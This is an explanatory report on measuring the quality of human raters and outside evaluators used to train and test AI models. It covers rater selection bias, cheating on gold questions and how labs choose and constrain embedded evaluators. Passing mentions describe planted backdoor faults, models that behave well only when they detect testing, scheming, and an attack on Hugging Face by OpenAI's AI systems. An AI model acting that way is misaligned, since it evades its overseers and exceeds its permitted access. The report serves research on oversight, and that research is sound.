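The model assumes that every item has one correct label and that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. When raters make the same mistakes, its estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose three of five raters copy their answers to yes-or-no questions from the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, while the other two work alone and are right 85% of the time. The three copiers always agree, so they win every majority vote, and step 2 gives them an accuracy of 100%. The independent raters match the chatbot only 71% of the time, so their estimated accuracy is 71%. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because the copiers' estimated accuracy is already 100%, and a firm that relied on these estimates would drop its two most accurate raters.

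The difficulty of the tasks can also distort a record. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* also describes an extension called GLAD, which gives each rater an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets the chance of a correct answer at $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\beta})$. A rater with an ability of 2 would be right 88% of the time on items with an easiness of 1, but only 60% of the time on items with an easiness of 0.2. Without a correction for difficulty, a rater who gets the hardest tasks will look less accurate than an equally able colleague, so whoever assigns the work can change the record.

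### Why the best scores tend to fall

When a firm picks its highest scorers, they usually do less well afterwards. This is called *regression to the mean*. Very high scores usually come from both skill and luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next test.

A firm can allow for this by combining a rater's score with what it knows about raters in general. Say the accuracy of its raters follows a Beta(16,4) distribution, a curve with an average of 80% on which about two-thirds of raters fall within nine points of that average. Mathematically, this is like starting every rater with 20 imaginary answers, of which 16 are correct. If a new rater then gets 48 of 50 gold questions right, the best estimate of their accuracy is

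$$\frac{16+48}{20+50} \approx 91\%$$

and not the 96% they scored. If they got 480 out of 500, the estimate would be about 95%, because the imaginary answers count for less as real ones accumulate.

The effect is strongest when a firm picks the best of a large group. If 100 raters all had a true accuracy of 80%, the top scorer on a 50-question test would probably get at least 46 right, or 92%. A manager would think this rater was exceptional, but the high score would be due to luck. Low scores, in contrast, understate accuracy. A rater who gets 33 of 50 right scores 66% but has an estimated accuracy of 70%.

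This correction also requires the firm to choose which group each rater belongs to. If it put raters without degrees in a separate group with an average of 60%, and gave that average the same weight, the rater with 48 correct answers would get an estimate of 86% instead of 91%. Two people with identical records could then fall on opposite sides of a 90% pass mark.

### Skill that lasts

Forecasting tournaments provide some of the best evidence that a track record can reveal lasting skill. In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a contest in which research groups recruited people to forecast the same world events. Each year the winning group, the Good Judgment Project, put its top performers into elite teams of "superforecasters". They stayed highly accurate over hundreds of questions and, contrary to expectations, did not regress to the mean two years in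 a row, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, with some regression. The tournament used the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. In the second year, random guessing would have scored 0.53, and the best superforecaster scored 0.14.

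Selection was only part of the reason. The superforecasters also had able teammates and a stimulating environment, and the project's researchers concluded that they were "partly discovered and partly created". If an AI company gives its best raters better training and more interesting work, their later success would not prove that the company had chosen the right people, since others might have done as well with the same help.

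Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied volunteers in a later IARPA tournament. They split 188 questions in half and compared how 326 forecasters did on each half. The correlation between a forecaster's two results was between 0.36 and 0.40, depending on the scoring method, so the record reflected real skill but also a lot of noise. Someone who was one standard deviation above average on the first 94 questions would typically be about 0.4 standard deviations above average on the next 94.

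Before any questions had been settled, tests of intelligence and thinking style gave some idea of which forecasters would do well. Once about 20 had been settled, past performance became the better guide. Until about 40 had been settled, the most useful part of that record was the number of forecasts a person had made, including updates to earlier ones, which predicted later accuracy better than past accuracy did. Adjusting for the difficulty and timing of forecasts also helped, but most of the practical benefit came from having some way to tell skilled forecasters from unskilled ones.

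The difference in skill is easier to see at the extremes. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) shows that the top 500 forecasters on the public site Good Judgment Open stayed ahead of the bottom 500 over several years. That does not mean a track record could separate the 700th forecaster from the 900th.

Forecasters are also unusually easy to score. Their answers can be checked against what happens, the organisers publish the scoring rule in advance, and forecasters answer many of the same questions. Raters may answer just as many questions, but the company that hired them often wrote the answer key, and some of their questions have no right answer.

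### When the job changes

An accurate record of someone's work in one job can still mislead a firm that uses it to fill a different job. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) tested the old joke that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. It used data on 38,843 sales workers at 131 US companies, which promoted 1,553 of them to manager between 2005 and 2011.

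A worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15% more likely to be promoted in a given month, according to VoxEU's summary of the research, *Promotions and the Peter Principle*. But among workers who became managers, those who had sold twice as much before promotion added 7.5% less to the sales of the people under them, after Benson and colleagues adjusted for differences between those people and for business conditions at the company.

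This alone does not prove that the companies gave sales too much weight. A weak seller needs some other strength to win promotion, so the weak sellers who became managers may have been unusually promising. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at borderline candidates, who were promoted only because their company was promoting many workers at the time. If companies had held everyone to the same standard of managerial promise, these candidates should have made equally good managers regardless of their sales. But the better sellers among them were again worse managers, which suggests that companies had set a lower bar for them. Benson and colleagues estimate that choosing purely for managerial promise would have made the average manager 30% better.

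They also found that the number of colleagues with whom a worker had shared credit for sales was a more useful sign of a good manager. Companies did not consistently reward this, and they may have had good reasons. Promoting top sellers motivates the sales force and protects managers from accusations of favouritism, and workers could fake collaboration by trading credit if promotion depended on it. Companies did give sales less weight when the new manager would run a large team, which suggests they understood that top sellers can make poor managers.

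AI companies and their suppliers face a similar choice when they promote raters to reviewers or recruit a professional red team from a leaderboard. A rater scores well by matching the answer key, but a good reviewer has to notice when a colleague's unexpected answer is better than the key. Sales is very different work, though, and good raters may also make good reviewers. A firm could find out by having candidates do some reviewing before promoting them, and it could reward good rating with money instead of promotion.

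### Recognised questions and borrowed answers

Gold questions work only if raters can't tell which ones they are. When the pool is small, questions repeat, and raters can warn each other about them. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, by Checco, Bates and Demartini, describes a system that automates this. A browser plug-in sends information about each rater's tasks to a shared server, which identifies the ones likely to be gold. For instance, if 200 raters mostly see different tasks but share a pool of 40 gold questions, any question that dozens of them have seen is probably gold. The system still worked when the researchers randomized the question order or generated new gold questions by program.

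The workers who used it spent longer on the flagged questions but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of the work went up. So this kind of cheating may do little harm to the data, but it does more harm to the track record. A rater who gets 95% of flagged questions and 80% of ordinary ones right will have a record of 95%, which is higher than that of an honest colleague who gets 88% of both.

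AI tools are a more common temptation. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a summarising task and recorded their keystrokes. They estimated that 33% to 46% used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the figure for a similar task at around 30%. Use fell by about half when researchers asked workers not to use AI and made using it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34% of Prolific participants admitted using language models for open-ended questions. These figures are for written answers by general crowd workers. Specialists under contract may cheat less, and people who only click the better of two answers have less to gain from cheating.

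Gold questions do little to catch raters who paste in a chatbot's answers, and may even reward them. A good chatbot will get most clear-cut questions right, especially if a reward model chose the questions, so these raters could have excellent records while adding no human judgement. This helps explain why the reviewers Cox described look for signs of AI in the writing and do not rely on wrong answers. OpenAI's rules for contractors even ban Grammarly, a program that corrects writing, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026).

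*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* also found that AI-assisted answers were high-quality but similar to one another. This is a problem for a firm that judges raters by agreement or with the Dawid-Skene model, because raters who use the same chatbot will appear to confirm each other's work.

### Can outside evaluators have a track record?

Outside evaluators produce far less evidence about how good they are than raters do. A rater may answer 50 gold questions in a week, while an evaluator may take years to complete ten assessments, each of a different model and perhaps with different methods. Serious failures are also rare, so most evaluators will have clean records whether or not they are good.

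Suppose an evaluator has made ten assessments without a known miss, meaning a serious fault that it failed to find and that later came to light. If its true miss rate is *m* and the assessments are independent, the chance of such a record is $(1-m)^{10}$, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 26%. So, at 95% confidence, its miss rate could still be as high as about 26%. The evaluator would need 59 clean assessments to bring that limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

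Even this limit is too low, because an evaluator can only miss a fault that exists. If only two of the ten models had a serious fault, the record contains just two real tests, and the limit rises to about 78%. In practice nobody knows how many of the models were faulty, since some faults may never come to light. Even a careless evaluator will have a perfect record if the models it checks happen to be safe.

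Warnings are just as hard to score. If an evaluator says a model is dangerous, the company delays the release to fix it, and no accident follows, we can't tell from the outcome whether the evaluator prevented a disaster or raised a false alarm.

Evaluators have no agreed way to measure the most serious risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of loss-of-control risk, the danger that people lose control of advanced AI systems, is still at an early stage. Companies publish results from tests of their models' behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. Companies' claims about safety are also too vague to prove or disprove. Two competent evaluators could therefore study the same model and reach different conclusions, and later events might never show which was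 right.

Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, therefore proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence and methods as possible. Other scientists could then judge the quality of an investigation without waiting for a disaster, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Cotra's example is METR's report on a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, which explained the methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and code.

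Detailed reports seem a better basis for judging evaluators than a count of their known misses, because even one can show a lot about how carefully they work. But readers can only check the evidence a report includes. A report could still look thorough if the evaluator never asked for an important set of records, or if the company asked for a damaging passage to be removed as a trade secret.

### Testing the evaluators

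Another approach is to give evaluators problems with known answers. Forensic laboratories do this with proficiency tests, which check how well their staff analyse evidence. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) suggest similar tests for AI evaluators. An accredited outside body would run them, and some would be hidden in routine work, where feasible, so that people don't know when they are being tested.

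Such *blind* tests can expose an evaluator that is too agreeable, as well as one that lacks skill. In an open exam, an evaluator has every reason to report all the faults it finds, but in what looks like an ordinary job for a paying client, it may be tempted to leave one out or describe it more gently.

A tester can create such a test by planting faults. For example, it could train a model to give false answers about one company's products, or to drop its safeguards when it sees a certain phrase, and then ask an evaluator to examine the model. Because the tester knows which faults it planted, it can score the evaluator. If the evaluator finds 17 of 20, its detection rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to 97%. The interval is still wide, but the result is far more informative than ten assessments with no known miss.

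Planted faults can also give a rough idea of how many real ones remain. If an evaluator finds 15 of 20 planted faults and six real ones, and both kinds are equally hard to find, there are probably about eight real faults in all, two of them not yet found. But real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. People can only plant faults they have thought of, and the most worrying real ones may be of a kind nobody expected. An evaluator could also learn to recognise the typical planted fault, much as raters learn to recognise gold questions.

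Blind tests would be difficult to arrange at a leading AI company. The tester would need a convincing model, and an evaluator with good access to the company's records might soon notice something odd. The company would probably have to help, and would then know which assessment was the test and could treat the evaluator differently. A tester could avoid some of these problems by altering an openly available model and posing as an ordinary client, but the results might not apply to evaluations of the most advanced systems.

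Kalkar and colleagues also separate an evaluator's skill from the quality of its methods. An evaluator may perfectly carry out a test of deception that does not measure deception. They want research bodies to check the methods themselves, and evaluators to admit when no reliable method exists for a question. Under their proposal, approval would cover only particular kinds of work, so a good record with classroom tutoring software would not qualify an evaluator to assess hacking. They say that no criteria or institutions currently exist for certifying AI evaluators.

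Evaluators could build a track record sooner by making predictions that can be checked within months. With each assessment, an evaluator might give the probability that someone will publicly defeat the model's safeguards within three months, or that the developer will have to withdraw a feature within six. Ten assessments with ten predictions each would yield 100 forecasts, though predictions about the same model would often be right or wrong together. The scores would show how well an evaluator understands the ordinary failures of AI systems. They would be weaker evidence of its judgement about a catastrophe that has never happened.

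## What does a model learn when its raters are chosen for agreement?

When raters are tested against a company's answer key, their scores on factual questions measure skill. On questions that careful people disagree about, such as whether a chatbot should explain lock-picking to someone who gives no reason for asking, their scores depend partly on whether they share the company's opinion. OpenAI's screen for InstructGPT raters tested skill and opinion together, and even a few contested questions can change who passes such a test.

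### How a short test can reverse a majority

Suppose a lab has 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 lean towards answering a certain class of borderline requests and 600 lean towards refusing them. The lab's test includes four such requests. The lab's staff would answer all four, and an applicant must match the staff on at least three to pass. Applicants who lean towards answering match the staff on each request with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.3.

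If the items are independent, an applicant who matches each with probability *p* passes with probability

$$4p^3(1-p) + p^4$$

which is 82% for the first group and 8.4% for the second. About 328 of the 400 pass, but only 50 of the 600. The new pool is therefore 87% answer-leaning, although most applicants leaned the other way. Nobody at the lab intended this, and nobody may notice, because all the lab sees is that 378 people passed a quality test.

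| Matches required | Answer-leaning who pass | Refusal-leaning who pass | Answer-leaning share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| 2 of 4 | 389 | 209 | 65% |
| 3 of 4 | 328 | 50 | 87% |
| 4 of 4 | 164 | 5 | 97% |

Even the most lenient of these pass marks turns the minority group into the majority. Its share would have stayed at about 40% if the test had used four factual questions that both groups answered equally well.

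The reward model then learns this difference. On a new request of the same kind, a rater from the original 1,000 would favour answering half the time (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3), so a reward model fitted to those choices would score answering and refusing equally. A rater from the new pool would favour answering 73% of the time, so the reward model would score answering about one point higher than refusing. If the lab takes the majority verdict of five raters, the gap widens, and answering wins on about 88% of these requests with the new pool, compared with 50% with the original.

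The test is also bad at keeping out careless people. An applicant who flips a coin for each item passes 31% of the time, nearly four times as often as a careful applicant who leans towards refusing.

### How much raters disagree

These numbers are invented, and the effect would be small if raters rarely disagreed. But they often disagree on safety questions. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that when new raters relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, only 72.5% of their labels matched the originals. They changed the label from safe to harmful on 15% of the prompts and from harmful to safe on 12%. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) found that "safe" and "unsafe" votes were nearly even for about a quarter of the chatbot conversations it studied.

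Some of this disagreement is related to raters' beliefs and backgrounds. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), raters who were more conservative or scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

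Ali and colleagues then trained models on each group's ratings. Across seven models, training on women's ratings produced answers about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than training on men's. So the choice of raters changed the models' behaviour slightly.

A person's background still predicts their individual judgments poorly. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests, most of them deliberately borderline, on a scale from 0 to 100. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27%. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between two ways of acting in everyday situations. Their choices differed little between demographic groups, although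 most raters lived in the United States or Britain.

These results mean that balancing a team by age, gender and ethnicity does little to balance its opinions. The lab in the example could fill every demographic quota from the 378 people who passed its test and still have an overwhelmingly answer-leaning team, because the test selected for that opinion directly.

### What filters remove

Labs also filter raters after the work is done, often by dropping those whose answers look unusual. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this by ranking raters with three common methods, including average Cohen's kappa, and removing the lowest-ranked first. They used two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers by other means, such as attention checks. One contained safety ratings from 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other was a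 survey of 207 crowd workers, 40 of them spammers.

The filters often removed honest dissenters and kept spammers. On the survey, no filter sorted people more accurately than treating everyone as honest. On the safety ratings, two of the three filters were more accurate than that, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and they were most accurate at 2% to 4%. Once a filter removed more than about 5%, the average labels generally moved further from those of the honest raters.

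The filters failed because they look for random answers, and real spammers' answers weren't especially random. Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who clicks "safe" every time will agree with the majority on most items, unlike a thoughtful person with unusual views. Fleisig and colleagues had only two datasets, so the 5% figure is a rough guide.

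A filter can also remove raters who contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe one rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls, and zero to a reworded version. They found that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

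The details suggest a smaller effect than 18.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues used the PluriHarms ratings and split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They repeatedly drew five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or about 11%, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150.

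The more consistent half of raters rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, so a lab that kept only those raters would probably get a more cautious model, though not necessarily a better one. The study measured consistency by how much a rater's scores varied within a topic, compared with that rater's scores in general. By this measure, someone who treats every question about self-harm as dangerous looks more consistent than someone who distinguishes a researcher's question from a request for a method. The filter may therefore remove some of the most careful raters.

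Asking raters the same question twice is a cleaner test because it needs no answer key and so doesn't reward them for sharing the company's opinions. A rater who disagrees with the company but gives the same answer both times would pass. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that this adds about 5% to the cost. The test can't show whether two consistent raters mean the same thing by "harmful".

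### How many raters an item needs

A lab needs enough raters per item to measure how divided people are. Suppose 60% of raters would refuse a request and 40% would answer it. A majority of the panel will favor answering 35% of the time with three raters, 32% with five, and 25% with eleven. AI research commonly uses three to five raters per item, so the recorded verdict on a divisive request depends heavily on which raters happened to see it.

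In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, studied how best to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item. They simulated comparing two models. One model's answers followed the same spread of opinion as the human ratings, and the other's had added noise, so a reliable test should prefer the first. They varied the number of items and the number of raters per item. In every dataset, about 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for a reliable comparison on at least one measure of performance, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

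The best split between more items and more raters per item depends on what the lab wants to measure. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more items if the goal is to match the majority's verdict, and more raters per item if the goal is to capture the range of opinion. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rating documents once each gave a more stable ranking of systems than rating half as many twice each.

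The 2025 simulation assumed that every rating came from a different person. In practice, one strict rater may judge hundreds of items and skew them all in the same direction. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* and found higher requirements. On a set of chatbot conversations, comparing majority verdicts reliably took 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters for each conversation. Some measures of the range of opinion needed only 1,000 ratings, but with 100 raters for each conversation.

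Adding raters reduces the influence of chance, but it can't correct a biased pool. In the worked example, going from five raters to eleven would raise the share of borderline requests on which answering wins from 88% to 95%, because the result would reflect the biased pool's opinion more reliably.

### When a lab should insist on agreement

Keeping every answer isn't a good policy either. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, distinguish noise, such as mistakes from tiredness or vague instructions, from real differences in judgement. If two people count how often a name appears in a document and get different totals, at least one is wrong, but if they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, both may have read it carefully. Some answers about sexism are still mistakes, and training on those teaches a model nothing about anybody's values. Kraus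 and Kroll would reduce the noise at its source with clear instructions, practice rounds and short tasks.

A lab also has to be able to apply its own policy, because it is responsible for what its product does, and a model trained on several hundred raters' personal policies would be hard to predict. If the lab has decided that its chatbot may discuss drug doses with anyone who asks, a rater who marks down every such answer is doing the job badly, even if the objection is reasonable. This is the strongest reason to select for agreement, and it applies whenever the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgement to more cases.

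The lab can ask raters two separate questions. "Does our policy allow this answer?" is close to a factual question if the policy is clear, and people who dislike the policy can still get it right. "Should a chatbot give this answer?" is a matter of opinion, so the lab shouldn't score it. If both groups in the example could apply the written policy correctly 90% of the time, about 95% of each would pass, and the pool would stay 40% answer-leaning. The lab would have raters who could follow its rules, and it could still learn from the second question that most of them would have written different rules.

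High agreement among raters doesn't show that the policy they are applying is sensible. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA project to classify violence on television, in which the researchers concentrated on getting their coders to agree. The coders did agree, and they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### Keeping the disagreement

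On matters of opinion, a lab can train on all the ratings instead of only the majority's. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that high agreement scores often come from removing the people or labels that differ, and recommends keeping the full range of answers.

Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement when they trained models to be less toxic. Keeping every rating reduced the toxicity score by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, taking the majority verdict by 0.158, using one rating at random by 0.146, and using only unanimous ratings by 0.039. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so the unanimous set was small, which may explain its poor result. But averaging and random selection both leave one label per answer, so the amount of data can't explain the difference between those two, and the ratings that random selection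 discarded must have contained useful information.

Keeping disagreement among raters only helps if the people who would disagree are in the pool. Experts chosen by a company and a broader group of raters can each miss things that the other sees. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), a diverse group of raters flagged AI-generated images that expert raters had called safe but that reflected social biases. The experts flagged some violent images that the diverse group had passed.

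### Panels drawn by lot

A lab that wants its raters to represent a population can choose them by sortition, the lottery used to fill citizens' assemblies. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried this in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, using PRISM, a public dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. They drew a panel of 145 from its 1,394 raters to roughly match US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. They trained one model on the panel's choices and another on all the raters' choices.

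To compare the two, they used 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 judged the models' answers to 3,000 questions based on those principles. It picked the panel's model 62% of the time, although that model had learned from a tenth as many comparisons.

A second version of the method casts doubt on whether representativeness explains the 62% win rate. It kept all the raters but weighted each by their chance of being drawn. Sana and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to averaging the training objective over every panel the lottery could have produced. If representativeness explained most of the 62%, the weighted version should have done about as well, but it won only 52% of the time. The panel may have been a lucky draw, or training on a smaller dataset may have helped in some other way. Several more draws would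 show how much of the gain is luck. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were based in the United States, so the panel matched the country's demographics better than it matched the experience of living there.

Sortition also requires someone to choose which population to draw from. A panel of US adults would be an odd choice for a chatbot whose users mostly live elsewhere. If the lab drew a representative panel and then applied the four-item test to it, the test would make the panel much less representative.

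### Publishing the answer key

Outsiders could spot a slanted test if they could see it. A lab can't publish gold questions that are still in use, because applicants would memorise them, but it could publish contested ones after retiring them, with its own answers and the share of applicants who disagreed. In the example, a reader would learn that the lab favoured answering all four requests and that half of all applicants' answers disagreed. The lab might have good reasons for its choices, but it could no longer present the result as the independent judgement of its raters.

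To check how raters were filtered, outsiders need the rejected raters' answers as much as the answer key. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their study, but only two were available, had several ratings for each item and still included the known spammers' answers. Outsiders could not check whether a filter had removed spam or dissent from the other 20.

### Models that grade in a panel's place

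A lab that uses a language model as a rater can check it against a sample of human judgements. If a test selected the humans, the check favours models that agree with the people who passed. A model that always favoured answering borderline requests, without reading them, would match the majority of five raters from the new pool 88% of the time and look well validated. It would match the majority of five raters from the original 1,000 only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

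A small panel can shape a very large dataset in this way. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), a collection of labelled sentences from AI models' written reasoning, the researchers wrote a test of whether candidates could apply the study's categories, and accepted the eight of twelve who scored above 60%. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 sentences labelled by those eight as examples, and it labelled all 56,931 sentences. The researchers checked that the model used each label about as often as the panel had. This check is reasonable when the task is to apply the researchers' own definitions, but it can't show where the four rejected candidates would have judged differently.

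The choice of grader model also affects the labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two of the models it compared gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of items, even when both came from the same family. A lab that tried several graders and kept the one that agreed most with its panel would be selecting for agreement a second time.

Telling a model to answer as a member of a group doesn't reliably restore the missing views, so for now a lab that wants to know what a group thinks has to ask its members. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a small model's ratings of images had almost no correlation with those of human groups (0.024, where 1 would be perfect agreement). When the prompt named a group, such as Asian women of Generation X, the correlation rose only to 0.23. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that such instructions moved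 a model's ratings in the same direction as the group's views for only 5 of 11 profiles.

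## How do labs choose outside evaluators, and what control do they keep?

Labs pick a few organisations as outside evaluators, often ones they have already worked with, and negotiate terms with each. No lab scores these evaluators against an answer key. Until recently, the terms mostly let evaluators test a nearly finished model shortly before its release. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

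### The promises of September 2026

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding evaluators inside AI companies because a model can do harm long before its public release, for example while a company's own staff are using it to write code. The main example from Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is an attack on the Hugging Face platform by OpenAI's AI systems. The problem arose during development, well before evaluators usually see a model, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can test those from outside.

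Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for every leading AI company to give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" in an essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this, without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

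As Anthropic describes it, both companies also pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge while giving evaluators far less access than an employee has. When OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators in November, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat, though perhaps a temporary one.

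### How the companies chose

Amodei's essay had already named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. On 18 September Anthropic said it would also work with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic published its criteria on 15 October, in a statement that also announced the start of METR's work and named SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, as another evaluator. By then it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

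One criterion is expertise in assessing advanced models, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong, such as when a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. Another is independence. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. These standards are sensible, and Anthropic may have applied them privately from the start. But it published them after choosing its evaluators, so they couldn't bind those choices the way standards published beforehand could have.

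OpenAI published more before choosing its assessors. On 22 September it listed four areas for outside assessment and seven principles for the work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The areas included the company's *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately, and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. OpenAI expected to divide the work among several assessors by expertise. The document gives much less detail about how an organisation might become an assessor than about what assessors should do.

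On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each got a task that suited its speciality. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have held an open competition, so evaluators they overlooked had no obvious way to apply.

Most of the chosen organisations had dealt with the company before:

- METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 and had recently tested OpenAI's monitoring systems.
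- Apollo had done several research projects with OpenAI, including a test of training meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing their own aims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the new work as building on them.
- Accenture had been a commercial partner of Anthropic since at least 2025.
- OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly turned it down.

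Earlier work gives a company useful evidence of whether an evaluator can keep secrets and ask good questions, and the evaluator learns where to look. Although Mowshowitz is critical of OpenAI's terms, he calls all four of its choices good. But a company can only gather such evidence about organisations it has already let in, so early access makes later access more likely, and an equally skilled newcomer would have no record.

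The terms of the new arrangements vary a good deal.

| Evaluator and company | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic may redact certain categories of information and decides what falls within them |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Attack models, assess their alignment and test safeguards | Many details still open when Anthropic announced the work |
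| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers | Restrictions on talking to employees and on publishing what they say |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour during a large training run | First phase covers one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Assess OpenAI's internal alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training by studying models' internal workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

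Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, and its work may well make OpenAI's models safer. But the main readers of that work are OpenAI's own researchers, so the public learns little from it about whether OpenAI is behaving responsibly.

### Access to people and records

METR's team at Anthropic seems closest to what the two chief executives promised. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

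OpenAI's evaluators have less access. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their unedited written reasoning. It will also see selected tests, many transcripts from past training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. It can ask for more, and OpenAI will decide whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which makes an unreasonable refusal more embarrassing for OpenAI, but it can't tell readers what is in records it hasn't seen.

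OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff, and may screen them for concerns about security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check people who will handle its most valuable secrets. But the check could also exclude critics, because "confidentiality" is broad enough to be used against someone who has published unwelcome findings.

Transluce has some protection against this. It can take disagreements about its working conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. If that fails, it may also go to the committee directly. The committee, which has authority over OpenAI's managers but belongs to the same organisation, will receive Transluce's complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version.

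METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run. OpenAI describes it as its largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful behaviour. This seems a sensible place to start, though METR could examine that run thoroughly and still miss a more worrying problem in a smaller one.

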